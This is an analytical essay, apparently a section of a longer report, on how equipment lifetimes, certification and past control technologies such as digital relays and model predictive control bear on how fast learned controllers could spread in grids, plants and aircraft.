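The two views so far disagree about whether slow equipment replacement and safety certification will remain a barrier to machine learning. Some people think the barrier could last indefinitely and still matter little, because learning software can bypass it and still reach physical equipment. Others think the delay it causes leads to deaths.

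### Round the slow parts

According to the bypass argument, long equipment lives and certification do slow the adoption of machine learning, but software can change what a plant or grid does without replacing or recertifying the equipment.

Machine learning can take over the choice of set points while the old controller stays in place. Suppose the owner of the pressure vessel installs a learned optimiser that sends a set point of 8.4 bar to a controller dating from 2010. The controller handles that number exactly as if an operator had typed it in. Nobody has changed its program or touched the shutdown system, so no assessor has a reason to visit.

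The certified layers remain in place, but the shutdown function's grade assumes that the outlet valve closes unexpectedly only once a year. If the optimiser's choices cause three such closures a year, the function no longer counts as rarely used and its grade is on the wrong scale, even though its certificate is unchanged.

Machine learning can also enter from outside, through new devices that nobody counts as part of the plant. If 200,000 homes have batteries that can each deliver 5 kilowatts, whoever schedules them from the cloud controls a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The batteries are household products, and no utility has to replace a relay or a turbine to connect them.

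Different groups have made parts of this argument for different reasons. Control engineers at NAMUR, an association of companies that run process plants, designed an "open architecture" that leaves the installed control system alone and adds a second channel for monitoring and optimisation, so that old plants can get new software without waiting for new equipment. Grid-security researchers Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor of Princeton saw a danger in the same kind of access. They argued in 2018 that an attacker who controlled enough high-power household appliances could disturb a grid without breaking into a utility. Their concern was hacking, but they too assumed that a grid's behaviour depends on equipment its operators neither own nor certify. AI guidance from CISA and its partner agencies covers operational technology as a whole, including software far from any certified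 safety function. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, has pressed the owners of solar and battery plants about how their inverters respond to faults.

The argument is weaker for a chemical plant than for a grid. If an optimiser set a vessel's pressure to 12 bar, the shutdown system would trip at 10, and the owner would lose some production. Engineers can also program the basic control system to reject any set point above, say, 8.5 bar. But such limits usually check one value at a time. A plant with 20 set points, each with a minimum and a maximum, has about a million combinations of extremes, and the hazard analysis will have considered few of them. On a grid, a limit on each battery does not prevent 200,000 batteries from following the same instruction at once.

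Much of this would also be true of ordinary software, though a learned optimiser's choices are harder to predict. A regulator who noticed the gap could extend the rules to optimisers and fleets of devices, which would make this workaround slow too.

If the bypass argument is right, counting the learned controllers in certified shutdown systems would be a misleading way to check whether the barrier holds. That count could stay at zero for 30 years while learning software came to choose most of the pressures, flows and schedules.

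### Old instruments in light aircraft

The case that delay reduces safety is best documented for small private aircraft. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Pilots have traditionally used airspeed to judge how close they are to a stall, but it is a rough guide because the stalling speed rises in a steep turn. An angle-of-attack indicator shows the margin directly. A joint committee of government and industry reviewed fatal accidents from 2001 to 2010 in general aviation, which is roughly all civil flying outside the airlines. Loss of control in flight caused 40.2% of the accidents it reviewed, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2026). Yet the pilots' association AOPA reported that general aviation made very little use of these indicators.

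Cost and certification were part of the reason. According to the FAA (2019), by the early 1990s product liability and the cost of certification had stopped manufacturers from building new light aircraft for training and private flying. Liability, which also makes owners hesitate to adopt learned controllers, therefore helped keep old aeroplanes in use. Adding equipment to an existing aircraft usually required a supplemental type certificate, an approval for changing a certified design. One maker of sun visors said this typically took 18 months to two years.

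The FAA eased approval three times:

- In February 2014, Hempe and Seipel (2014), in *Approval of Non-Required Angle of Attack (AoA) Indicator Systems*, let manufacturers of the indicators declare that they met an industry standard, and let FAA offices rely on that declaration without a factory audit. The device had to stand alone, sharing only electrical power with certified systems, and carry the label "Not for use as a primary instrument for flight."
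- The FAA's *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016) offered a similar route for other optional equipment whose failure would have only minor effects. The visor maker got its first approval in six weeks, and the founder of a company that makes a small cockpit display put the cost of bringing it to market about 90% lower.
- The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) took effect on 30 August 2017. It replaced detailed design requirements with statements of the result an aircraft must achieve, and let manufacturers use accepted industry standards or propose a method of their own. An advisory committee had told the FAA that the old rules were a major barrier to safety upgrades, and that manufacturers thought they could limit their business risk only by avoiding novel designs.

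### What happened to the accident rate

General aviation has become safer, but the timing of the improvement doesn't match the reforms well. The fatal accident rate peaked at 1.12 per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal 2011, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. The FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) puts it at 0.83 in fiscal 2017, which ended a month after the new design rule took effect. The rate then rose to 0.95 in 2019 and fell unevenly to 0.68 in 2024. The preliminary figure for 2025 is 0.61, and the GAJSC newsletter *FlySafe Flyer* (2026) gives 0.52 for fiscal 2026 up to 24 August.

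So the fatal accident rate had already fallen by a quarter from its 2011 level before the largest reform began. The 2016 policy can't have contributed much in its first years either, since the FAA had issued only about a dozen approvals under it by February 2019, some of them for USB chargers and tablet mounts. Between 2017 and 2024 the rate fell by 18%, but the number of fatal accidents fell by only 7%, from 209 to 195. The rest of the improvement came from an estimated 14% rise in hours flown. The FAA estimates those hours from a survey, and the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned before the reforms that the survey's weaknesses made it impossible to assess general aviation safety with confidence.

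Even a useful device could have no visible effect on these totals. Suppose that loss of control causes 80 fatal accidents a year, that a fifth of aircraft have an angle-of-attack indicator, and that it prevents one in ten of these accidents in the aircraft that have it. It would then prevent between one and two fatal accidents a year, whereas the yearly total rose by 50 between 2021 and 2022.

There is little evidence about the indicators themselves. FAA (2026) cites flight data in which pilots of equipped aircraft lowered the nose more in the turn before landing, and a simulator clinic where 90 pilots trained with the indicators and reported more confidence in avoiding a stall. Neither measured accidents. At the time of the GAJSC (2017) update, the joint committee was still planning to find out how many aircraft had the device. The magazine Flying reports that retrofits have since declined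 and blames fading publicity and unenthusiastic flight instructors, so certification was not the only obstacle.

New instruments don't always help, either. In March 2010 the NTSB, the US accident investigator, adopted a study of light aircraft built between 2002 and 2006. Max Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training* reports 1.03 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours for aircraft with digital displays, against 0.43 for those with conventional instruments. In AOPA's *NTSB studies glass cockpits and safety*, the head of the association's safety foundation explains that owners use aircraft with digital displays for longer flights, often in bad weather. That could account for much of the gap, but the study still offers no evidence that the displays saved lives.

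The FAA forecast that the 2017 rule would bring $27.8 million in benefits, $17.9 million of them in safety, for $3.9 million in costs. It attributed the safety gain to new requirements on stalls and icing, which made that part of the rule stricter. It expected cheaper certification to save mostly time and money.

### Relays that fail unnoticed

Protective relays are a better example of how old equipment can be dangerous, because the mechanism is clear. An electromechanical relay uses the force of an electric current to move a metal part that trips a circuit breaker. Its calibration can drift over the years, and nobody finds out until a technician tests the relay or it fails to disconnect a faulty line. A digital relay measures the current with a microprocessor and checks itself continuously.

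Middlekauff and Genz (2025), in *Digital Protective Relays Demonstrate Superior Reliability and Improve System Performance*, put numbers on the difference. They work for a company that makes digital relays. If a relay fails at a rate of λ a year and technicians test it every T years, a hidden failure lasts half the interval on average, so the chance of finding the relay dead when a fault comes is

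q = λ × T/2

NERC allows up to six years between tests of the old relays. With that interval and a failure rate of 0.001 a year, the probability that a relay is not working when a fault occurs is 0.003. For a digital relay that reports its own failure and is replaced within a day, Middlekauff and Genz calculate a probability of 0.0000024, less than a thousandth of that.

That figure is based on the digital relay detecting nearly every failure. They also cite field data in which self-checks caught a little over three quarters. NERC lets owners of self-checking relays wait 12 years between tests. If the other failures stay hidden that long, q is about 0.0013, and the new relay is only a little more than twice as good as the old one. Middlekauff and Genz say that monitoring the relay's inputs and contacts can catch the failures that self-checks miss, but the owner has to set that up.

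The same calculation suggests that some of the waiting was sensible. The manufacturer's relays averaged 300 years between failures in 2006, against 1,140 in 2025. At the 2006 rate, with a quarter of failures hidden for up to 12 years, q would be 0.005, which is worse than for the old relay. Owners who replaced everything early would therefore have relied heavily on the self-checks catching every failure. That reason for waiting is much weaker for owners still running 40-year-old relays in 2026.

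### Why this is not yet a case for learned controllers

Neither example involves machine learning. An angle-of-attack indicator displays a reading, and the pilot decides what to do. When companies applied under the 2016 policy for autopilots whose motors move the main flight controls, the FAA directed them to the ordinary certification process. A digital relay acts by itself, but engineers wrote its logic, and its self-checks compare the device with a specification. A learned controller could pass every check on its hardware and still respond badly to a situation missing from its training data. The examples support replacing worn equipment with conventional digital equipment and easing approval for devices that can do little harm.

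People who worry about delay can answer that the reasoning applies to any controller that would prevent more accidents than it causes. The FAA (2019) says the 2017 rule helps research on simplified controls for small aircraft, and that the research eventually aims for fully automated flight and fewer losses of control. Such automation need not use machine learning, but a rule that states only the required result doesn't exclude a learned controller by its wording, as a detailed design rule might. The controller's maker would still need evidence that it is safe, and the hours of testing calculated earlier are hardest to collect where failures kill people.

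### Where the four views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions:

- How fast does equipment turn over? Long service lives protect a plant only if learning software has to wait for new equipment. They also prolong the use of relays that may already have failed.
- What does certification cover? If it stops at shutdown systems and flight controls, the bypass argument is strong even if those systems never change. If regulators extend it to set points and fleets of small devices, much of the way round closes.
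- Can the rules absorb learning systems? If assessors find a kind of evidence they can accept, the barrier only bought time, and people who think delay costs lives get their remedy. If they can't, it may last where failures are worst.
- Do money and politics push faster or slower? Energy savings, rising demand and governments in a hurry push one way. Liability pushes the other, and so does the public's reaction to the first serious accident that investigators trace to a learned controller.

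## How long control equipment stays in service

Equipment that carries electricity, water or gas usually lasts much longer than the equipment that controls it. Engineers call transformers, cables, pumps and pipes primary equipment, and relays, controllers and communications gear secondary equipment. A learned controller doesn't need a new transformer, so how soon one can be installed depends on how long the existing control equipment lasts.

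Rod Hughes Consulting, an Australian adviser on substation protection, quotes a rule from CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers, that primary equipment lasts about 40 years on average and secondary equipment about 20. A substation's owner therefore replaces the controls once during the life of the primary equipment. The trade publication NS Energy has a similar list of lifespans for hydropower stations. MWRA's *Expected Useful Life of Capital Projects* gives the lifespans that the Boston area's water authority assumes. Cadent's *Electrical, Instrumentation and Telemetry on Offtakes & PRS* covers the sites where a British gas network takes gas from the national pipelines or lowers its pressure.

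| Typical life in years | Primary equipment | Control equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Substations (Rod Hughes Consulting, quoting CIGRE) | 40 | 20 |
| Hydropower (NS Energy) | generator 40, switchyard 45, step-up transformer 50 | protection, voltage regulator and plant control 20, turbine governor 30 |
| Water (MWRA) | pumps 20, pipes 50 to 75, tunnels 100 | 10 |
| Gas pipeline sites (Cadent) | not listed | instruments 15, telemetry and programmable controllers 10 |

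Published equipment lifetimes are planning assumptions, and they differ between lists. The California State Water Board's *Typical Equipment Life Expectancy* gives a water main only 35 to 40 years and pumping equipment 10 to 15. Control-room computers have the shortest lives. *Keeping Your SCADA System Current*, from the engineering consultancy Ruekert & Mielke, advises water utilities to consider replacing them every three to five years. A 60-year water main could therefore outlast half a dozen sets of controllers and a dozen or more generations of control-room computers. Supervisory optimisation runs on these computers, so machine learning is easiest to introduce at the level owners replace most often.

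### How old the equipment really is

Few companies publish the ages of their control equipment. Energex does in its *Asset Management Plan Protection Relays* (2024), which covers 25,380 protective relays on two networks in Queensland.

| Type of relay | In service | Expected life | Older than that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical | 7,432 | 45 years | about 1,000 |
| Analogue electronic | 2,573 | 25 years | about 1,020 |
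| Microprocessor | 15,375 | 20 years | about 1,370 |

About 13% of the relays are past their expected life, including 40% of the analogue ones. The company estimated many of the ages because its records are incomplete.

Most old relays stay in service because they still work. The two networks recorded 52 failures in the year to June 2023, or about one relay in 490. To renew every relay on schedule, they would have to replace about 1,040 a year, 20 times as many as failed. The 20-year figure for microprocessor relays is also based on limited experience. The networks began installing them in the early 1990s, so the oldest are little more than 30 years old, and it is too early to know whether a typical one would last 25 years or 40.

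In *The Useful Life of Microprocessor-Based Relays* (2019), Haas, Leoni and colleagues at the relay maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories followed 12,761 relays that the company made in the 1990s and designed to last 20 years. After 25 years, the failure rate showed no sign of wear-out. They also tested 11 relays that had spent 19 to 25 years in substations, and all still met their specifications. The company has an interest in this result, and its failure rates may be too low because it doesn't hear when customers retire relays. However, figures from two utilities also suggest long service lives, with about three quarters of their relays older than 20 years still in use.

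Owners keep primary equipment past its nominal life too. Hydro Ottawa, which distributes electricity in the Canadian capital, reports that about 54% of its assets have reached the end of their typical useful life. The IEC, which publishes the functional safety standard, has warned that at the current rate many developed countries would need hundreds of years to renew their whole grid. Utilities often publish figures on aging assets when they ask a regulator for money, which gives them a reason to make their equipment sound worn out. Even so, published lives are a poor guide to when a device will leave service.

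### What makes an owner replace a working device

Owners mostly replace control equipment because something around it has changed, not because it has failed. Two of the utilities that supplied data to Haas and colleagues estimated that 80 to 90% of the relays they removed had not failed.

A shortage of spare parts is a common reason for replacing equipment. CIRED's *Lifetime Extension Options for Electrical Equipment* (2023), a report by distribution engineers, notes that parts typically become obsolete ten years after manufacturing ends. When a model goes out of production, Energex may take working relays out of service and keep them as spares for the rest. It most closely monitors models with 20 or fewer units in use, because if one fails and there is no spare, customers can be left without power while engineers design a replacement.

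A supplier can stop supporting a device well before it stops working. AusNet's *Secondary Systems* (2025), a plan for the transmission grid in the Australian state of Victoria, gives about 15 years as the age at which modern digital relays become obsolete. After that, the owner gets no fixes for faults or security holes, and fewer technicians know the equipment. The plan lists 937 of some 5,400 relays as obsolete, about one in six.

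Security rules can force owners to replace control equipment sooner. Britain's network security regulations of 2018 cover the control systems of essential services, and Wales & West Utilities, a gas distributor, gives compliance with them as one reason for its 2026–2031 control equipment programme. National Gas Transmission, which runs the national gas pipelines, plans to completely replace the control systems at its remaining compressor stations so that they can withstand cyberattacks, according to its *RIIO-GT3 Control System Replacement FEED Framework* (2025). The contracts for the design studies alone would run from 2026 to 2034, so even a programme with a legal deadline can take most of a decade.

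The strongest reason to replace a relay is often to gain a new function. One utility in the relay maker's data replaced every relay on its highest-voltage lines because its old communications were obsolete and fibre-optic cable had become available. In Auckland, Vector's *Electricity Asset Management Plan 2019-2029* describes electromechanical relays that are still reliable but depend on failing copper signalling wires. *Balancing Substation Design Service Life to Meet Changing Service Conditions*, by Gardner, Bettler and colleagues (2022), who include engineers from two American utilities and the relay maker, separates how long a relay can work, often 25 to 30 years, from how long it suits the business. The paper suggests replacing relays in year 12 instead of testing them a second time, which moves the cost from maintenance to capital spending. It also notes that utilities sell their old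 relays on eBay to buyers who pay for the remaining years of use.

Replacing one device can also mean replacing the equipment around it. AusNet used to replace relays one at a time, but mixing old and new technology complicated the wiring, caused errors and required more outages. It now replaces the whole protection scheme around a transformer or line, including parts that would have lasted longer.

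### How fast an owner can go

Control equipment is a small part of a grid's cost. Ausgrid, which runs a Sydney network, planned to spend 1,195 million Australian dollars on replacements over five years, according to its *Asset Replacement Programs* (2023). Communications, control and protection made up 69 million of that, less than 6%. Scheduling an outage and finding engineers' time are often harder than finding the money. On the Victorian grid, each line has two independent protection relays, and the operator allows one to be out of use for planned work for only eight hours. After that, the line may have to be switched off.

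Companies can still replace relay panels much faster if they choose to. *Implement a Relay Replacement Program to Enhance System Performance and Flexibility* (Allen, 2019), also from the relay maker, describes American Transmission Company's plan to renew about 50 panels a year for ten years at a total cost of $121 million, or about $240,000 a panel. The Texas utility Oncor replaced 170 in under six months by using one standard design. The two companies differ in size and in the work involved, so the sevenfold gap in annual pace is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a utility with a strong enough reason could renew its panels in far less than their service life.

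Rod Hughes Consulting points out that regulated utilities usually write off control equipment over 15 years. On that schedule, a utility with 300 substations would replace the control equipment in 20 of them every year, but few utilities come close.

### The arithmetic of turnover

Suppose a company owns N controllers whose ages are spread evenly from new to L years, and it replaces each one at age L. After t years it has replaced a fraction t/L of them, so N(1 − t/L) of the originals remain. If the fleet grows by a fraction g each year, it now contains N(1 + g)^t controllers. As long as t is no greater than L, the share installed since the start is

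share of new equipment = 1 − (1 − t/L) / (1 + g)^t

After ten years this gives:

| Service life | No growth | 3% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100% | 100% |
| 15 years | 67% | 75% |
| 20 years | 50% | 63% |
| 30 years | 33% | 50% |
| 40 years | 25% | 44% |

A water utility that replaces its controllers every ten years, as the Boston authority assumes, would have replaced all of them by 2036, while a grid owner that keeps relays for 40 years would have replaced only a quarter of them.

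Growth adds new equipment at every new site, which matters most where existing equipment lasts longest. Enlit, citing the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports that the world's grids have almost doubled in length over 30 years, or a little over 2% a year. The IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) projects that electricity use will grow at close to 4% a year in the near term. The amount of control equipment may grow more slowly, since one modern relay does the work of several old ones, and AusNet thinks its total may fall. A chemical plant or a town's waterworks may not grow at all.

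Assuming evenly spread ages overstates the share of new equipment when a fleet has been growing for a long time, because its equipment is younger than the assumption implies and fewer units are due for replacement. If the 3% growth had already lasted decades, the share of new equipment after ten years would be 57% for a 20-year life and 37% for a 40-year life. Ages in real fleets are even less evenly spread. Most of the Queensland microprocessor relays, for example, date from after 2000, so many will reach 20 years at about the same time.

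The formula also counts every new device, whether or not it contains machine learning. In a fleet of constant size whose devices last 20 years, learned controllers first offered in 2030 would make up half of the fleet by 2040 if every buyer chose them, and a tenth if one buyer in five did.

### New software on old equipment

All of this assumes that new behaviour needs a new device, whereas the bypass argument relies on old controllers following set points from new software. For the pressure vessel, that software would run on a server connected to the plant network. Every few minutes it would read the pressure, the flow and the compressor's power use, run its model and write a new set point into the controller's memory. An engineer first has to configure the vessel's control loop to accept outside set points, and should also make the controller return to a safe set point if the server stops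 sending them. Refineries have connected conventional optimisation software in this way for decades.

If the controller supports only an old communications protocol, the engineer can add a gateway, a small computer that translates between the old protocol and a modern one. Suppliers also sell upgrades that fall between an add-on and a full replacement, such as GE Vernova's *Life Cycle Management* kits for upgrading older relays and substation controllers to current models.

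A firmware update replaces the software inside a device, so one release could put a learned model into thousands of controllers, provided that their processors can run it and the supplier still supports them. Twenty-year-old devices usually meet neither condition. Newer ones are easier to change, and AusNet now expects the control units in its substations to accept remote firmware updates. A controller bought in 2027 with conventional software could therefore be running a learned model long before it wears out.

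Each large substation on a power grid has a remote terminal unit, a box that sends readings to the control room and carries commands back. Operators can already use it to open circuit breakers and adjust transformer voltages, and software in the control room could send the same commands. AusNet has about 5,400 relays but only 78 remote terminal units, so a learned system could reach most of the switches on Victoria's transmission grid through them without anyone replacing a relay.

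### What stands in the way

Some sites need new equipment before they can use learned control. Nearly 40% of the relays in Queensland contain no microprocessor, so they can't accept data from a server or software updates. The worst-rated model of terminal unit in Victoria can't communicate with modern relays and is running near its capacity. Some of Cadent's 1,307 gas sites have electricity only for uses such as heating and lighting, and have no link to a control centre.

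Elsewhere, suppliers can make the connection difficult. Some use their own protocols, charge for a licence to write data, or keep the password to the controller's program. The maker of a compressor may also refuse to cover damage under warranty if another company's software was setting the compressor's speed, and an owner who depends on that maker for repairs may want to avoid a dispute.

Security zones are probably the hardest barrier for software that runs in the cloud. NIST's guide recommends dividing a plant's network into zones, with firewalls controlling what passes between them. A common arrangement sends readings out to the office network but blocks commands from coming back in, so a cloud service can recommend a set point but can't change it. To let the model change set points directly, the owner has to either move it to a server inside the control zone, where the plant's access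 and update rules apply, or open an inward path that an attacker might also use.

Security rules therefore push owners to replace old controllers with ones that are easier to connect, but also restrict what may connect to them. The compressor stations that National Gas Transmission rebuilds for cyber resilience will probably be better able to run learned software than the old ones, but with tighter restrictions on its use.

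Overcoming these obstacles takes negotiation, engineering and approval, which may need months or a few years, whereas a relay may take decades to wear out. It is hard to know how many plants have already overcome them, because asset plans record the number and age of a company's devices but seldom how many accept set points from other software. Cadent's plan includes the number of sites that its control centre monitors or controls, but the figure is redacted in the public version.

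An added server can only do work that tolerates some delay. The gas network's sites typically send their readings to the control centre once a minute, which is frequent enough for choosing set points but too slow for a relay that has to clear a fault. Allen describes digital relays that can trip in as little as a millisecond, so a learned model that decided when to disconnect a line would have to run inside the relay. The age of the equipment therefore still limits the use of machine learning for this kind of protection, and a new relay would also have to satisfy the people who approve protection systems.

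## How quickly earlier control technologies spread

Owners have often waited to adopt new kinds of device, whereas the turnover arithmetic assumes that every buyer chooses them as soon as they are on sale. Suppliers of digital relays, programmable controllers, model predictive control and synchronised grid sensors all had to persuade cautious owners, as sellers of learned controllers must now.

### Digital relays

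Westinghouse developed a digital relay between 1969 and 1971, according to the online reference work Encyclopedia.pub. Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories (SEL) sold its first microprocessor relay in 1984, to Otter Tail Power Company in Minnesota. SEL had set out to make a protective relay, but Otter Tail bought the first units only to show repair crews where on a line a fault was. In an account on SEL's website, the founder jokes that perhaps nobody would trust a power system to relays made by "a professor in his basement". The relay was first used to inform people, as machine learning mostly is in plants today.

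Some companies still had few digital relays 22 years later. Myrda and Udren (2006), in *System-Wide Replacement Strategy for Substation Protection and Automation Systems*, report that over 80% of the relays at Michigan Electric Transmission Company were electromechanical. If the company had replaced its relays evenly over 45 years, the life that the Queensland networks expect of electromechanical relays, and had bought only digital ones from 1984, about half would have been digital by 2006. The company must have replaced its relays more slowly, kept buying electromechanical ones after 1984, or both.

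Other utilities were further ahead. *Highlights From The North American Study of Electric Power Utilities*, by the market researcher Newton, describes a 2006 survey of 112 of them. Digital units made up 65% of the relays on small generators but only 31% of those on busbars, the heavy conductors that join a substation's lines. A false trip at a busbar disconnects everything attached to it, which may partly explain the lower share. For some types of relay, up to 18% of new purchases were still electromechanical. T&D World reported that more than half of North America's transmission line relays were digital when Newton's firm finished a wider study in late 2006. Digital relays therefore took about 22 years from SEL's first sale to become the majority on transmission lines, and nuclear stations were slower still.

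Replacement may have sped up since. In 2016, 55% of utilities told the same firm that more than half of their relays had been in service for over 15 years. By 2019 the share had fallen to 35%, according to Newton, in *A Researcher’s Perspective on the North American Protective Relay Marketplace*. Both figures are the utilities' best guesses, and the two surveys may not have covered the same companies.

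### Programmable controllers

Plants have had programmable digital controllers since 1969, according to *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016). Before that, many controllers ran on compressed air, and changing the control strategy could mean changing the tubing. The new controllers could run almost any control method, but most plants kept the one they already had, PID, a short formula that moves a valve according to how large the error is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Plants tended to replace old controllers one for one, and their engineers already knew how to tune and repair PID loops.

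Good counts of how quickly plants bought these controllers are scarce, but there is evidence that buying them changed little. In 2018 the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) asked its members which control methods had had a high impact in practice, and 66 of the 77 replied (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020, *Industry Engagement with Control Research*). The table gives some of the results from IFAC (2019).

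| Control method | High impact in 2018 | Low or no impact in 2018 | High impact expected within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 91% | 0% | 78% |
| Model predictive control | 62% | 11% | 85% |
| Intelligent control | 24% | 38% | 59% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 38% | 44% |

These are opinions, and people who join such a committee probably think well of advanced control, yet they ranked PID first 49 years after plants could buy hardware that runs something else. The closest category to learned control is "intelligent control", a loose label that usually includes neural networks. The history suggests that an owner can buy a controller able to run a learned model and then use it for decades exactly like the old one, so the turnover figures in the previous section are closer to an upper limit on how fast learned control could spread than to a forecast.

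### Model predictive control

Model predictive control is the closest precedent for a learned optimiser, because it is software that sits above the PID loops and chooses their set points. On the pressure vessel it would work like this. Every minute, the software takes the latest measurements and uses a model of the vessel to predict the pressure over, say, the next half hour for different sequences of valve movements. It looks for the sequence with the lowest

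cost = Σ (predicted pressure − target)² + w × Σ (valve movement)²

that keeps the pressure and the valve within their limits. It then makes only the first movement, measures again and repeats the calculation. The weight w, which an engineer chooses, makes the controller gentler as it gets larger.

*A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) traces model predictive control to engineers in industry. Shell first used its version in 1973, and another group described its own in 1976. Universities had had a theory of optimal control since the early 1960s. It spread widely in fields such as aerospace but had little effect on process plants, partly because it couldn't handle limits on valves and pressures well, and plants often make the most money at those limits. Qin and Badgwell think culture may have mattered more, since plant engineers either didn't know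 the theory or thought it impractical.

Savings drove the spread of predictive control. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) notes that better PID control has mainly technical benefits, and that a large economic gain usually requires software that optimises the set points. Suppose the vessel's pressure must stay below 8.5 bar and varies by 0.4 bar either side of its target. The target can be no higher than 8.1 bar. If predictive control halves the variation, the owner can raise the target to 8.3 bar. One of the first applications earned about $150,000 a year on an oil refinery's distillation column, and another saved $220,000 a year in energy at a plastics plant. These gains are easy to show a manager, but they come from running closer to the limit, which is the drift that worried Rasmussen. The software may hold the plant there more steadily than an operator would, but the plant has less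 safety margin when the software fails.

Suppliers reported more than 4,600 applications of model predictive control by 1999, about twice as many as four years earlier, or growth of roughly 19% a year. Refining accounted for 67% of the applications that Qin and Badgwell could classify. Chemical plants took longer to adopt the method. Nonlinear models, which can describe a process whose response changes with conditions, were used in 93 applications, or 2%. The total is a rough measure because each supplier decided what to count. An application might control one variable or several hundred, and the survey left out many that companies had built for themselves.

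Model-predictive control is still most widely accepted in refining and chemicals, according to Badgwell and Qin's *Model-Predictive Control in Practice*. Samad and colleagues add paper machines, and note that airliners still use PID loops, partly because of certification. Adoption is uneven even within chemicals. *A tutorial overview of model predictive control for continuous crystallization* (2025) reports that PID still dominates industrial crystallisation, a common step in making medicines.

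### Why predictive control stayed where it was

Skilled labour was a large part of the cost of model predictive control. Each controller needs a model of its own unit, which engineers usually build by deliberately disturbing the plant and recording the response. They then have to tune the controller. In *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues give an example with one input and one output in which a sensible value for the tuning weight w could lie anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Larger controllers have many such weights. Samad and colleagues point out that a chemical reactor's output may be worth tens of millions of dollars a year, so its owner can easily afford an on-site engineer to look after the controller. A small food factory or a town's waterworks may not be able to.

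Work continues after installation as raw materials change and equipment wears, and the model gradually becomes a worse match for the plant. Forbes and colleagues, two of whom worked for the oil company Saudi Aramco and one for the supplier Honeywell, cite a Japanese survey in which a third of users said responding to this decline was a major problem. Forbes and colleagues thought many industries needed software that a limited workforce could maintain more than they needed better algorithms.

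Operators can also reject a controller that works. Forbes and colleagues describe a paper machine with two moisture targets, where one steam valve reaches its limit during a disturbance. Separate PID loops would hold the first target and let the second drift. The predictive controller allows a small error in the first to reduce the error in the second. The overall result is better, but it can look like a mistake to an operator used to separate loops. Some operators switch the controller off whenever they don't understand it and leave it off for the rest of the shift. Others leave all responsibility to the controller and blame it for every problem.

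An adaptive predictive controller, which updates its own model, would need much less upkeep. Suppliers had a strong commercial reason to sell one, but Qin and Badgwell found only two on the market by 2003, which they attributed to the difficulty of adaptive control in real plants. Simpler PID controllers that tune themselves had sold very well. The four technologies in this section all spread eventually, so they make adoption look more certain than it is, since some useful ideas, such as adaptive predictive control, stall for decades.

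### Grid sensors

A phasor measurement unit records the voltage and current at one point on the grid 30 to 60 times a second, while older systems report every few seconds. It timestamps each reading by satellite, so engineers can measure the phase angle between distant substations, which widens as the grid comes under stress. This angle changed rapidly before the blackout of August 2003, which cut power to 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

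The 2003 blackout gave utilities a strong reason to install synchrophasor sensors, but most waited for money. In *Synchrophasor Applications for Wide Area Monitoring and Control*, Overholt, Uhlen and colleagues counted fewer than 500 in North America in 2009, all of research grade, while the trade body GridWise counted fewer than 200. The 2009 stimulus law offered federal grants, which companies had to match, and by about 2015 there were nearly 2,000 sensors. The US Department of Energy counts over 1,000 installed with this support, in projects that cost more than $328 million, or about $330,000 a sensor, including communications and analysis software.

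These totals include both sensors that feed automatic control and sensors that only inform people, but other evidence suggests that few fed automatic control. *The Pulse of the Grid* (T&D World, 2013) reports that the Bonneville Power Administration in the Pacific Northwest then ran the only sensor network in the western grid designed to act automatically within a split second. Overholt and colleagues describe a "confidence gap" between using the data for later analysis and trusting it in live operation. In later analysis, the data cut the time engineers needed to study a disturbance by as much as 75%, and a wrong reading did no immediate harm. Before using the data for live control, utilities wanted protection against hackers and a backup for the satellite clock. Norway's control room operators had been reluctant to accept even new displays based on the data.

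Automatic uses had long been available. In the 1990s engineers developed a relay for a field trial on the link between Florida and Georgia that used measurements from grid sensors to predict, in about a quarter of a second, whether a disturbance would settle. Two decades later Overholt and colleagues still treated such uses mostly as research. Subsidies had increased the number of sensors at least fourfold in six years but had done little to bring them into automatic control, so the number installed would have been a poor guide to how much of the grid relied on them for that purpose.

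### Rebuilding around the new technology

The economic historian Paul David offered a general explanation for such delays in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), an essay about factory electrification. According to History News Network's account of his argument, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was still little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. Steam-powered factories stacked their machines on several floors around one engine, which drove them all at the same speed through belts. Replacing the engine with a large electric motor saved a little. Owners gained more by putting a motor on each machine, which let them arrange the building around the flow of work. In *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), Devine dates the change to between 1880 and 1930 and finds that lower energy use mattered less than greater output from the same capital and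 labour.

The plants that bought programmable controllers but kept their old PID loops were like factories that attached an electric motor to the old drive shaft. Utilities have gained more from rebuilding. Michigan Electric Transmission Company moved from piecemeal upgrades to a plan to replace the protection and control equipment in all 82 of its substations. Myrda and Udren argue that this approach can be the cheapest way to upgrade. In Kentucky, two utilities adopted automation in 2021 that finds a fault and routes power around it, and SEL reports that they needed digital relays at key points to get the full benefit. Gardner and colleagues describe a utility in the southeastern United States that bought complete, ready-made control houses for its substations in the early 2000s. The control houses monitored equipment continuously, which let the utility run it at higher ratings and put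 off building more.

If David's mechanism applies to machine learning, adding a learned optimiser to an existing plant would bring modest savings. The large savings would come from plants designed around the optimiser, perhaps with smaller storage tanks and thinner margins because the software is expected to keep everything in balance. These plants would take decades to replace the old ones. Manual operation, the fallback that safety agencies recommend, would also be hardest in the plants where machine learning saved the most.

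### Whether machine learning will follow the same path

Predictive control was software, but its owners paid mainly to model each plant and to connect, tune and maintain the controller, so a free copy of the program would have saved them little. This weakens the most obvious reason to expect learned controllers to spread faster than relays did, which is that software can be copied at almost no cost.

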